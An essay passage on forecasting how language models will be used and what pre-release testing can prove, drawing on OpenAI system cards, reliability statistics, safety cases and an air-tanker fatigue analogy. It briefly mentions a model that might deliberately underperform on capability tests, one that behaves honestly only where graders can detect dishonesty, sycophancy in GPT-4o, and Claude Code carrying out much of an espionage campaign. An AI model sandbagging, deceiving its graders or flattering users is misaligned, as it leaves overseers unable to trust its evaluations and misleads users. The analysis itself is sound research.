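The prediction that came closest to failing was about disinformation. OpenAI's testers thought GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor. GPT-4 may well have been able to write propaganda that well, but propagandists still had to find readers for it.

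The GPT-3 paper was more accurate about timing. Its researchers monitored forums where people discuss fraud and malware. They found a lot of talk about misusing GPT-2 just after its release, but fewer experiments and no successful deployments after that. They judged that low- and mid-skilled criminals were no immediate threat, partly because the models were unreliable. For example, if 1% of a propaganda bot's posts are gibberish, a person has to check all of them. The researchers suspected that models would eventually become consistent enough to interest criminals more, and this later happened.

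The GPT-4 system card was also roughly right about what the model could do at the time. Outside security experts found that GPT-4 could draft phishing messages but was poor at building working attacks. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran the model in a loop that let it execute code and gave it tasks such as phishing a particular person. The center judged the model ineffective at surviving and spreading on its own. So by early 2023 OpenAI had already considered that an AI agent might commit crimes, well before agents could do much.

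### Why a list can look better than it is

The prediction "writing assistants" was so broad that it was almost certain to come true. Nine months after GPT-3's launch, Digital Trends' *Language supermodel* counted more than 300 applications. One wrote letters to help tenants ask for a rent reduction, another put legal documents into plain English, and another turned film titles into emoji. OpenAI showcased a customer-support search tool and dialogue for a virtual-reality character, both close to uses the GPT-3 paper had listed.

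The tenants' tool counts as predicted in the sense that it is a kind of writing. But its founder noticed that the letters sometimes made stereotyped assumptions about the tenant's gender or class, and a tester who had read only "writing assistants" would have had no particular reason to look for such assumptions.

Two different scores help here. The *hit rate* is the share of predicted uses that arrived. The *coverage* is the share of actual use that somebody had predicted:

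coverage = Σ wᵢ, summed over the predicted strata only

where w is each stratum's share of use, as before. Someone who predicted that people would use Claude Code for programming was right, so the hit rate is 100%. But programming made up only 8.7% of sampled sessions in Cowork, so for Cowork that same prediction has a coverage of 8.7%. (This is an extreme case, since Anthropic built Cowork for the other uses.)

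Both scores depend on how narrow the categories of use are. If the only category is "tasks involving text", everyone gets 100% on both, and the scores are uninformative.

Predicting a use correctly also doesn't guarantee that anyone tests for it. The GPT-4 card mentioned sycophancy in a footnote, and its section on overreliance was mostly about users who trust wrong answers or lose skills. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* discussed companionship and noted that some early testers seemed to be forming connections with the model, according to Inquirer's *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact* (2024). When OpenAI released its sycophantic update eight months after this warning, its pre-release checks still didn't cover emotional reliance.

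### The misuse OpenAI met first

*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what OpenAI found after offering GPT-3 to outside developers for almost two years. The company had worried most about influence operations. By March 2022, it had stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

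OpenAI says it didn't anticipate some of this misuse, and anticipated other kinds but not how common they would be. It had anticipated spam, which was on the 2019 list. Racist role-play is harder to classify, because OpenAI had predicted abusive posts on social media, where the abuse has a target, but a person acting out a fantasy with a chatbot may never show it to anyone.

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports on an October 2020 workshop about GPT-3. Researchers there were already discussing, among other things, whether to worry more about spammers out for profit or about states spreading disinformation.

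Misjudging the proportions made OpenAI's early safeguards less effective. OpenAI first aimed its rules and detection systems at the risks it expected, such as misleading political text. It also capped the length of GPT-3's output, because past propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. When it let a few customers generate longer texts in a pilot, it found that the cap had little effect on policy violations. It came to think that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, might be more dangerous.

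OpenAI's account is good evidence that spam and ugly role-play were more common than it had expected, but weak evidence that influence operations were rare. OpenAI reviewed each application before it could go live, which probably kept some propagandists away, and a competent intelligence service is harder to detect than someone selling miracle cures. OpenAI also gave no count for each type of misuse.

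### Predictable performance and unpredictable uses

A developer can predict its next model's average performance fairly precisely and still be surprised by what the model can do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explains how both can be true.

Training reduces a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text. Loss falls with computing power, C, along a curve called a power law:

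L = a × C⁻ᵇ

Researchers estimate the constants a and b from smaller models. Each doubling of computing power multiplies the loss by 2⁻ᵇ, as long as the model's size and training data grow together. A company can therefore estimate how much a larger budget will reduce the loss, which makes large models a safer investment.

But loss is an average over many kinds of text, and any single task is a tiny part of it. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than a particular day. Their clearest example is three-digit addition in GPT-3. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

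Some of that jump may come from the marking, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability q, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability q³. If q rises from 20% to 43% to 93%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.8% to 8% to 80%, much like GPT-3's results. A researcher who had tracked single digits would have predicted the ability. This weakens the claim that abilities appear without warning, but it helps a developer only if somebody has thought to track the right ability.

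A model that accepts any text may have abilities that nobody discovers until someone makes the right request. For example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could steer it to any subject, so the game in effect gave them general access to the model.

To show how a harmful ability could go unnoticed, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict which of a set of defendants in Florida would reoffend. They chose this task because its harm is obvious, and they don't think anyone should use a language model for it. Their largest model, a general one that nobody had built to predict crime, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm for defendants. When the prompt included race, the model's false-alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

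Anthropic's surprise at how people used Claude Code suggests that the argument about uses has held up well. The claim that specific outputs are unpredictable now needs to be qualified somewhat, because OpenAI can use its replay method to roughly forecast how often a new model will misbehave in familiar kinds of conversation. But developers can't replay conversations from a use that doesn't exist yet.

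Ganguli and colleagues also say more about abilities than about uses, and a system's abilities do not always predict how people will use it. People confided in ELIZA, for example, although it could do very little. A developer that knew all of its model's abilities would still have to guess what people wanted from it.

### Experts, forecasters and surveys

For GPT-4, OpenAI guessed which areas were riskiest, recruited more than 50 experts in those areas, and had them probe early versions of the model. It then adjusted its guess and repeated the process. It chose the areas based partly on problems with earlier models and partly on which subjects users were becoming more interested in.

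OpenAI acknowledges that its way of choosing experts favoured risks already on the minds of academics and AI companies. Many of the experts had advanced degrees or industry experience, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. Chemists and security researchers will find chemical and security problems, but they may not think of a lonely person talking to the model late into the night. The experts also mainly tested what the model could do. Those who worked on weapons, for example, were not trying to estimate how likely anyone was to use it for that purpose.

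In a scenario exercise, the organisers choose a date and make a few assumptions about the technology, and participants write out how particular people, such as a nurse, a landlord or a fraudster, might use it. They then use these accounts to work out what a developer should test now. The exercise can identify uses that an attack on the model would miss, but the results still depend on who takes part.

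OpenAI also asked forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions how changes to the GPT-4 launch would affect the risk of a race between AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would reduce that risk. OpenAI didn't wait the extra six months, so nobody can check that part of the forecast. Predictions of misuse can also be hard to check, because a warning can look mistaken afterwards if it led the developer to block the use.

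Surveys of the public can reach people whom a developer would never think to consult. A researcher could ask a representative sample what they would use a new system for, then ask the same people a year after release what they had used it for. Their predictions would probably be poor if nobody had tried the product. People may also leave out uses that embarrass them, so it would help to compare their later answers with usage data.

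### Tools that list uses and harms

Language models can produce a hundred ideas in a minute, so researchers have built tools that use them to brainstorm. These tools have different starting points, which affect what they can find.

According to *RiskLens* (2026), a tool called AHA! takes a description of a planned system and generates examples of how its failures could hurt different groups of people. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) presents a similar tool. A team enters a use, and GPT-4.1 writes one specific risk and assigns it to one of six categories. The tool can also search the web for related incidents. Both tools start with a use that somebody has already thought of, so they can help a team find new harms but are less helpful for finding new uses.

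Farsight starts with the prompt a developer is writing for an application. It finds reports of past incidents that are close in meaning to the prompt, then generates possible uses, the people each use might affect and the ways it might harm them. The developer can edit all of these.

*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) addresses uses most directly. It has a language model generate possible uses of a technology and sort them by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. Nine studies with 25 AI practitioners tested it on facial recognition. The practitioners found the uses realistic and thought people were likely to adopt them, even though many were new to them. They rated the risk classification as 94.5% accurate.

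The 94.5% figure measures practitioners' agreement with how the tool had classified the uses, not how many of those uses later appeared. The evaluation in *Farsight* (2024) also relied on judgement. Its 42 participants came up with 895 distinct potential harms, some with the tool's help, and three raters scored each one for likelihood and severity. The raters didn't always agree. For example, they rated the likelihood that an email tool would leak text from other people's messages as 3, 1 and 2 on a four-point scale.

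Similar evidence supports simpler aids, such as assessment forms. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, teams filled in one of three established forms for an imaginary video chatbot, which was either general-purpose or made for job interviews. The study concluded that such forms can help people imagine harms, and noted that they had received little testing.

These evaluations measure whether an idea seems plausible or useful, which is reasonable for brainstorming. To test whether a tool can predict new uses, a researcher would have to save its list before a model's release, wait a year, classify a sample of real conversations, and calculate the hit rate and coverage. The researcher should also compare the tool with a simple baseline, such as last year's list of common uses. If the tool covers no more of the new use than that list does, it doesn't help much with prediction.

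Today's models can't be fairly tested on predicting the uses of GPT-3, because their training data describes those uses. A fair test on past uses, which would avoid the wait for new ones, would need a model whose training data ended before GPT-3 came out, and such models were much worse at brainstorming.

### How much a developer could foresee

One view is that developers can foresee most kinds of use, though not their scale. OpenAI's lists support this view, as does the long history of people confiding in chatbots. The GPT-4 system card even outlined the move to agents. Knowing the broad kind of use is often enough for a safety tester to start designing tests.

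Research by the economist Eric von Hippel gives a reason to expect less from lists of predicted uses. He has spent decades studying products that users developed before any manufacturer did. He argues that the person with a problem knows it in detail, but that passing all that detail to a manufacturer is expensive. He calls such knowledge "sticky". As a result, the first solution often comes from what he calls a *lead user*, someone who has a need before most of the market does.

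Language models make this kind of invention unusually easy. A surgeon needs a workshop to make a better instrument, but a ChatGPT user can try a new use by typing a prompt. Digital Trends quotes Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, who admired the creativity of GPT-3's users and said some had worked in areas where she hadn't expected the model to know much.

Prediction is still possible if von Hippel is right, because developers can watch lead users, as Anthropic did before it built Cowork. The difficulty is telling which unusual uses will spread, since the new uses of GPT-3 also included turning film titles into emoji.

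These two views are compatible, since one concerns broad kinds of use and the other concerns details. Together they suggest that testers can use a list to decide which strata need a measured failure rate, p, in the formula for the overall failure rate. A list is a poor source for the shares, w, which have to come from actual use.

In 1980, David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, society can still change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this and recommended choices that are easy to reverse.

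OpenAI made a similar argument when it launched GPT-3 in 2020. It said that because it is hard to predict what people will do with a model, it felt safer to keep the model on its own servers and widen access over time than to publish something it couldn't take back. Hosting weakens the dilemma because the model stays technically easy to change, but restricting a use is still much harder when hundreds of millions of people depend on the model than when 300 applications do. A developer that releases open weights gives up most of its control on the first day, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

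### What staged release adds

*Staged release* means making a system available in steps and studying what happens after each one. OpenAI tried this with GPT-2, publishing only a small version in February 2019. In May, it published a version with 345 million parameters and shared larger ones, including the full model of 1.5 billion, with selected partners. It considered evidence of real use and experts' guesses about uses it couldn't see. It also considered how soon others would build something similar, which limited how long waiting could help.

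GPT-2 was released in stages, from the smallest model to the largest, so the public tried weak versions first. If Ganguli and colleagues are right, this is a poor way to discover uses, because a small model may lack the abilities that make a use attractive. For example, watching people use a model that can't add would not reveal the market for AI bookkeeping.

With GPT-3, OpenAI limited the audience instead, starting with a private beta and trying riskier features with a few customers. This gives better evidence, because the early users have the actual model. For example, OpenAI had capped output length because of a prediction that a small pilot later showed was wrong.

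But early users may differ from later ones. GPT-3's first customers were largely developers whose requests for access had been approved, and they were unlikely to have proposed uses such as racist role-play in those requests. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral third party choose who gets early access, to reveal a wider range of uses. This would also protect auditors, who might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering findings.

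Small pilots can also miss rare uses. If one person in 10,000 will put a model to some dangerous use, a pilot with 1,000 typical users has less than a 10% chance of including such a person. Some uses also develop slowly, because people have to learn what the system can do and come to trust it, so a short pilot can miss them even if it includes every future customer.

OpenAI now sees its early caution about GPT-2 as disproportionate to the model's power. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* favours "iterative deployment", in which the company learns how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one. This is probably the best way to find uses that nobody can list in advance. But people can be harmed while the company is learning, and it learns only about the harms it measures. Its A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o did not measure flattery.

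## What tests before release can prove about untested uses

Developers must decide at release how much their test results prove, even if they can't list every future use. Engineers who build telephone networks and nuclear safety systems have faced the same problem for decades, because even ordinary software has far more possible inputs than anyone can test. They have good methods for uses that appear in the tests, and some for uses that are rare or becoming more common. Tests prove almost nothing about a use that doesn't exist yet, unless the harm requires an ability that the model lacks.

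### Operational profiles

Musa and Ackerman (1989) point out in *Quantifying Software Validation* that an input that works and one that makes a program fail can differ by a single bit among thousands. Since nobody can try every input, they treat inputs as random draws. An *operational profile* is a usage mix that engineers write down before they test, listing what a program will have to do and how often. Musa (1999) gives part of a profile for a phone service in which 15% of operations are fax calls. Testers who follow that profile make about 15 of every 100 tests fax calls.

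If testers draw cases at random from the profile, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate in the field, as long as neither the software nor the profile changes. Testers can also depart from the profile on purpose and correct for it, if they know how much the departure changes the failure rate. In Musa and Ackerman's example, testers limit repetition, which makes failures twice as frequent in testing as in real use, so they halve the measured rate.

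An unplanned difference is harder to correct. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), from Bell Labs, describes a large industrial system whose reliability in a beta test before general release differed from the prediction. The researchers attributed the gap to a difference in operational profile.

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) shows how to adjust a limit on a program's failure rate when its pattern of use changes, by comparing how often each segment of code runs under the old and new patterns. In some cases, this gives a maximum failure rate that holds for any change in use. The method probably wouldn't help much with a language model, which runs largely the same code whether someone asks for a recipe or for malware.

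### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a system fails in a share q of its uses, and testers draw n independent cases from its profile. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 30,000 tests, that limit is about 0.01%. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

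Nuclear engineers rely on this kind of calculation. Engineers tested the computer that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British power station, in 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it fails in at most one emergency in 1,000 (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016, *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*). After 5,000 tests without a failure, engineers can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.09%.

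The calculation assumes that the tests match real use, that they are independent, and that testers would notice any failure but found none. These assumptions suit a reactor's protection system better than a language model. The protection system normally returns to the same starting state after each shutdown, which keeps the tests independent. But testing a language model on 30,000 rewordings of 300 questions may provide little more evidence than 300 tests. Judging whether advice about a marriage was harmful is also much harder than seeing whether a reactor has shut down. If the graders miss half of the failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

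When nuclear engineers see a failure, they correct the software and restart the tests. Everyday failures are too frequent in language models for this to be practical, so the rule of three is more useful for rare, severe harms. For common failures, testers can calculate a range for the failure rate from the number of failures they observe.

The bound also applies to the whole mix, and the bound for any one part may be much higher. If only 30 of the 30,000 tests concerned legal advice, the bound for legal advice alone is 3/30, or 10%.

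### Adding an untested use

Suppose a new stratum appears after release and takes a share u of all use. If R is the old overall failure rate and q is the new stratum's unknown failure rate, the new overall rate is

R′ = (1 − u)R + uq

Suppose a system fails in 0.01% of tested uses, and 1% of its uses after release are new. If every new use fails, the overall failure rate rises about a hundredfold, to about 1.01%. To keep the overall rate under 0.02%, the developer needs fewer than about 1% of the new uses to fail. If it knows nothing about how often new uses fail, it has to keep them below about 0.01% of all uses.

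The table gives the highest failure rate in the new stratum that would keep R′ at 0.02%, and the number of tests without a failure needed to establish, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher.

| New stratum's share of use | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100% | None |
| 0.1% | 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 1% | 300 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 2,700 |

Testing a new use is therefore cheap once somebody knows about it. A stratum that has grown to 1% of use needs 300 clean tests, compared with the 30,000 behind the original figure. (If R is also a 95% bound, the two together hold with at least 90% confidence, so a careful developer would run somewhat more tests.)

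A failure rate of 100% is unrealistic for most work, because people give up on a tool that always fails. But some users want the harmful result. When a criminal uses a model for extortion, every successful use counts as a safety failure, so the failure rate for a new criminal use may be close to 100%.

A fairer objection is that the formula leaves out what testers have learned from other uses. A model that behaves well in forty kinds of use will probably behave well in the forty-first, and a sensible forecast would include that evidence. Testers have to judge how much weight to give it, based on how similar the uses are. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall but in 38% of those about spirituality, so a tester who had sampled every other subject would have greatly underestimated the rate for spirituality.

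### Rare uses and the Good–Turing estimate

Some untested uses already exist but are too rare to have appeared in a sample. A simple method can estimate how common these uses are in total. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War while working on the German navy's Enigma codes, according to McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*. Operators chose part of each key from a book, and Turing wanted to know how likely they were to pick an entry they had used before.

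His colleague Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published the method with animals as the main example. If an ecologist catches N animals, and n₁ species appear exactly once among them, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is approximately

n₁ / N

This is because an animal removed at random from the sample can stand in for the next arrival. Its species is new only if no other animal in the sample belongs to it, which is true of n₁ of the N animals.

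The same reasoning works for requests to a language model. If a developer sorts 100,000 requests by type and finds 400 types that occur only once, the estimated chance that the next request is of an unseen type is about 0.4%. The true chance could be higher. McAllester and Schapire prove an upper bound that holds however common or rare the types are, and for these numbers it is about 3.3% with 95% confidence. With 10 million requests and the same share of requests whose type occurs only once, the bound would fall to about 0.7%.

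The answer also depends on how finely the developer divides requests into types. If every wording counted as a separate type, almost every request would be new.

The estimate is most useful to a developer that lists the types in a sample and then writes tests for each. In the example, about 0.4% of use would fall outside those tests. With u = 0.4% in the formula for R′, the developer could still keep the overall rate under 0.02% if fewer than about 2.5% of those uses failed. A developer that draws its tests at random from real requests doesn't need this extra step, because a random draw can include rare types and the rule of three already allows for that.

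Software testers use the same method. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for flaws. If a fuzzer runs for a week and finds nothing, the method can bound the chance that its next input will expose a flaw. Böhme checked several of these ecological estimates in a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs and found them reasonably accurate. But the bound covers only inputs from that fuzzer, and an attacker who searches differently may find a flaw much sooner. The same limit would apply to automated safety tests for a language model.

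The Good–Turing estimate can't cover uses that don't exist yet, because it assumes that the next item comes from the same population as the sample, which McAllester and Ortiz describe as a "fixed distribution". An ecologist can use a sample of a forest's beetles to estimate how many of them belong to species nobody has caught, but not to predict which insects a cargo ship will bring next year. Similarly, a sample of Claude Code sessions from when nearly all its users were programmers might have given a good estimate of rare programming tasks, but it could not have shown that business operations would make up a third of sessions in Cowork, a product that Anthropic hadn't yet built.

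### Bounds when the mix changes

Another problem arises when a lightly tested use becomes common. Bishop and Povyakalo calculated how tightly tests with no failures still bound the overall failure rate when the mix of uses no longer matches the mix tested.

Let nᵢ be the number of clean tests in stratum i and pᵢ its unknown failure rate. With 95% confidence, the results are consistent only with failure rates for which

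n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … ≤ 3

The 3 works like a budget. A failure rate of 1% in a stratum with 100 tests uses up 1 of it, while the same rate in a stratum with ten tests uses up only 0.1. The worst case is the one that spends the budget where it raises the overall rate most, in the stratum whose share of use is largest relative to its number of tests. If wᵢ is the stratum's new share, then

R ≤ 3 × the largest value of wᵢ/nᵢ

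When the tests match the mix, wᵢ/nᵢ is the same for every stratum and the formula reduces to the rule of three.

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example in which 3,000 tests without a failure, spread across five classes of emergency, put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. Only six of those tests belong to the rarest class. If that class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of use, the bound rises to about 4%. An earlier formula by another researcher gives 0.2% for the same case, which is far too low.

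Extra tests would fix most of this. With 300 more tests in the rarest class, a rise of ten percentage points in any one class would raise the bound only to about 0.22%. With 300 more in each of the five classes, which would increase the total number of tests by 50%, the bound would stay at 0.1%.

A developer could go further and make a claim that holds for any mix of the known strata. To keep R below 0.02% even if one stratum came to account for all use, it would need 15,000 clean tests in every stratum, or 150,000 for ten strata. If it could be sure that no stratum would exceed half of use, 7,500 in each would be enough.

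These bounds make the same assumptions about independence, detection and clean results as the rule of three. They also assume that each use belongs to exactly one known class and that the failure rate within each class stays the same. Agents can change that rate, because errors that people used to catch while revising a blog post in chat may remain when Claude Code writes the post from one prompt.

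The simple formula also needs at least three tests in the worst stratum. If a stratum has no tests, the system could fail every time in it without using any of the budget, so the stratum's whole share goes into the bound. This gives the same hundredfold rise as before. Extra tests can protect a developer only against growth in uses it has already thought of.

### The argument from inability

If a developer can show that a model is unable to cause a particular harm, it doesn't need to know how people will use the model. For example, a model that can't find and exploit a weakness in a server can't do so for any user, in any language or product.

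This argument appears in *safety cases*, in which a developer sets out and defends its reasons for thinking that a system is safe enough to release in a particular setting (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case for a model that many people can use in open-ended ways. The case rests on the claim that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. An example in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* makes the broader claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". If that is true, the failure rate for serious harm is zero in every stratum, including those nobody has imagined.

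*Safety Cases* (2024) explains how a developer might support such a claim. A *red team*, acting as attackers, lists ways the model could cause a catastrophe. It then designs *proxy tasks* that the model should be able to do if it could carry out the attacks. The testers try to make the model succeed, including by fine-tuning it on human demonstrations. They can also give it easier versions of the tasks. If the model fails even those, there is a *margin of safety* between what it can do and what would be dangerous.

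When the margin is wide, the argument can be very strong. GPT-2 struggled to stay coherent over a few pages, so it is hard to think of a use in which it could have carried out a major cyberattack alone. A sample of its uses could not have supported such a broad conclusion.

The argument fails if testers miss an ability. A model may do much better with a carefully written prompt, and an advanced one might deliberately do badly on tests. Fine-tuning helps reveal hidden abilities, but it can also fail, for instance because there are too few demonstrations or because the model would succeed by a different method from the one demonstrated. *Safety Cases* says researchers don't yet understand well when fine-tuning reliably reveals what a model can do.

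Abilities can also grow after release without any change to the weights. Developers and users give models new tools or *scaffolding* (prompts and software that help a model plan and carry out a task). A red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding before everyone else does, so the margin has to be wide enough to allow for later improvements. Otherwise the developer has to watch for them and be ready to withdraw the model, which it can't do once other people have the weights. People can also combine models, and testing one model doesn't show what someone could do by splitting an operation among several companies' models.

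Many harms require no special ability. The sycophantic GPT-4o did harm by agreeing with people, which any useful assistant must sometimes do. A model that couldn't agree with people, or write a friendly message to a lonely person, would be useless, so the argument from inability hardly applies to the use that surprised OpenAI in April 2025.

Inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it can't do the harm in question, also rule out fewer harms as models improve. *Safety Cases* rates their scalability as weak, because systems able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities. In February 2025, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* used an inability argument about cyberattacks as its worked example, partly because it considered such arguments a near-term priority. Nine months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Code had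 carried out most of an espionage campaign. Developers of the leading models can no longer rely on inability to rule out cyberattacks.

They then have to argue that safeguards prevent the harm or that the model wouldn't cause it. *Safety Cases* calls these control arguments and trustworthiness arguments. In a control argument, the red team assumes that some users will try as hard as they can to get round the safeguards, so the result doesn't depend on how many people try. But the argument covers only the kinds of harm the red team tried to cause. A trustworthiness argument depends on the model's good behaviour in tests continuing in new conditions, which is difficult to show in advance. For example, a model that has learned to please its graders may behave honestly only where they can detect dishonesty.

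### Conditional safety claims

A developer can still publish a useful figure if it states the conditions under which the figure holds. Using the earlier numbers, it could say that fewer than 0.02% of uses of this version of the model, with these tools, end in a defined harm, provided that untested uses make up less than 0.01% of all uses. It would add the confidence level and list the strata it had tested. It would also have to give the largest share of uses that each tested stratum could reach before the 0.02% bound rose. Bishop and Povyakalo's method gives these shares.

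The 0.01% condition is mathematically valid but so strict that it is almost useless in practice, because a public chatbot might break it on its first day. In the Good–Turing example, about 0.4% of requests already belonged to types that weren't in the sample.

The developer could loosen the limit on untested use by arguing for a ceiling on q. If it has good reason to think that no more than 1% of new uses would end in the harm, untested use can reach about 1% of the total. It might think so because the harm requires an ability the model has only just begun to show, or because similar models have behaved well when people found new uses for them. These are judgements, and the developer should publish the ceiling next to the safety figure so that outsiders can dispute it. It could also make a weaker promise that assumes nothing about q. With up to 1% untested use, it could promise a failure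 rate below about 1.01%, which might be acceptable if the failure is clumsy prose but not if it is help with suicide.

The limit on untested use should therefore depend on the possible harm. ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion messages a day, and 0.01% of that is 250,000. That may be tolerable if the worst outcome is a wrong date in an essay. But if a single failure could help someone kill thousands of people, no practical limit is low enough, and the developer has to rely on safeguards or on the model being unable to help.

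When untested use exceeds the limit, the developer no longer has the evidence to support its safety claim, though the system may be as safe as before. The developer needs to test the new use, which may take only a few hundred cases. Detecting that the limit has been exceeded can take more work than the tests. To confirm by random sampling that untested use is below 0.01%, a developer would have to check about 30,000 uses and find no untested ones.

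## Military aircraft turned into firefighting tankers

Between 1994 and 2002, three former military aircraft lost wings in flight while fighting forest fires in the United States, killing all eight people aboard. They were flying as *air tankers*, which drop chemical retardant to slow a fire. Their wings had lasted through their military service, but firefighting put much heavier loads on them.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that all three wings failed because of metal fatigue, in which repeated loads start a crack and make it grow. The details below come from the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter to the government agencies responsible.

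| Aircraft | Accident | Length of fatigue crack | What covered it | Flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-130A transport | Pearblossom, California, August 1994 | At least 1.5 cm in the wing skin and 2 cm in the plate over it | A reinforcing plate (the skin crack) | 20,289 |
| C-130A transport | Walker, California, June 2002 | 30 cm | A reinforcing plate | 21,863 |
| P4Y Privateer, a Navy aircraft from 1944 | Estes Park, Colorado, July 2002 | 53 cm | The retardant tanks | 8,200 since 1969; earlier hours unknown |

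The letter gives both C-130As 19,547 hours of military flying. The NTSB's *Aviation Accident Final Report* on the Walker crash traces that figure to a transfer order, which recorded 19,546.8 hours for the Walker aircraft. The match seems more likely to be a copying error than a coincidence, so the 742 later hours that the letter implies for the 1994 aircraft are doubtful. The two documents also give different years for the Walker aircraft's retirement from the Air Force, 1978 in one and 1986 in the other. The Walker aircraft flew about 2,316 hours after its military service, roughly a tenth of its total.

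### The loads in firefighting

Engineers express the load on a wing as a multiple of the load in steady level flight, which is 1 g. When an aircraft pulls out of a dive at 2 g, its wings carry twice its weight. Tankers often dive towards a fire along a canyon wall, drop their retardant and pull up sharply, in air that the fire has made turbulent.

Jewel, Morris and Avery measured these loads for NASA in *Operating Experiences of Retardant Bombers During Firefighting Operations* (1974). They recorded 337 hours of flying and 1,178 drops by two DC-6Bs, a type that airlines also flew. In 10% of the drops, the load reached or exceeded the design limit for manoeuvres. One pilot, avoiding a canyon wall hidden by smoke, pulled 3.9 g, more than the ultimate load, which is the most that designers expect a structure to withstand.

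The tankers experienced loads between 2.0 and 2.4 g about once an hour, almost 1,000 times as often as aircraft in airline service. The airline sample was nearly six times as long, so the ratio implies that it contained only about two such loads, and one more or fewer would have changed the ratio a great deal. Even with a few more, the tankers would still have experienced these loads hundreds of times as often. The researchers may also have understated the difference, because they counted only the largest upward load in each drop for the tankers but every manoeuvre for the airliners.

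The effect on the airframe depends on the aircraft. According to the NTSB, a NASA study of another tanker, the P2V, found no adverse effects.

The Walker aircraft was pulling about 2.4 g when its wings broke, above its 2.0 g limit with flaps extended. Lockheed, which made the aircraft, calculated that the centre wing failed at about 30% of its design strength, so an undamaged wing should have survived that load.

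### Fatigue and Miner's rule

A paper clip survives one bend but breaks after many. Similarly, a load far too small to break a wing can lengthen a crack slightly each time it occurs. To estimate how long a part will last, engineers need its *load spectrum*, which is how often the part bears loads of each size in a given kind of flying.

*Miner's rule* turns a load spectrum into an estimate of damage:

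D = Σ nᵢ/Nᵢ = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here nᵢ is the number of times the part has met loads of size i, and Nᵢ is the number of loads of that size that would break it if it met no others. Engineers expect the part to fail when D reaches 1. Take an invented part that meets only two sizes of load:

| Load | Number that would break the part | In 1,000 transport hours | In 1,000 firefighting hours |
|---|---|---|---|
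| Light | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Heavy | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Damage, D | | 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.021 | 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12 |

The part would last about 48,000 hours in transport work and 8,300 in firefighting. Heavy loads come 100 times as often in firefighting, but damage builds up only 5.7 times as fast, because light loads cause most of the damage in transport work. A large increase in heavy loads, like the one NASA measured, can therefore shorten a part's life by a much smaller factor.

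The ratio in the invented example matches that of a real tanker. The Canadian company Conair operated a firefighting version of the Fokker F27, a transport aircraft. According to the NTSB, Conair gave it a *damage rate factor* of 5.7 in 1996, so 1,000 hours of firefighting count as 5,700 hours of transport flying. If a manual calls for an inspection every 2,000 transport hours, an F27 that only fights fires needs one about every 350 hours.

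A damage rate factor is an average, so it underestimates the wear on an aircraft that spends its time in steep canyons. Miner's rule also ignores the order of the loads, which can affect how fast a crack grows. AFGROW, a website that hosts an American handbook on aircraft design, explains that engineers now simulate an aircraft's life flight by flight to account for this order.

Miner's rule resembles the formula for a system's overall failure rate, with counts of loads in place of shares of use and 1/N in place of each stratum's failure rate. But fatigue damage accumulates, so returning a tanker to transport work slows further damage without repairing the wing. A language model's overall failure rate, by contrast, falls as soon as its users go back to safer tasks.

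### Maintenance inherited from the military

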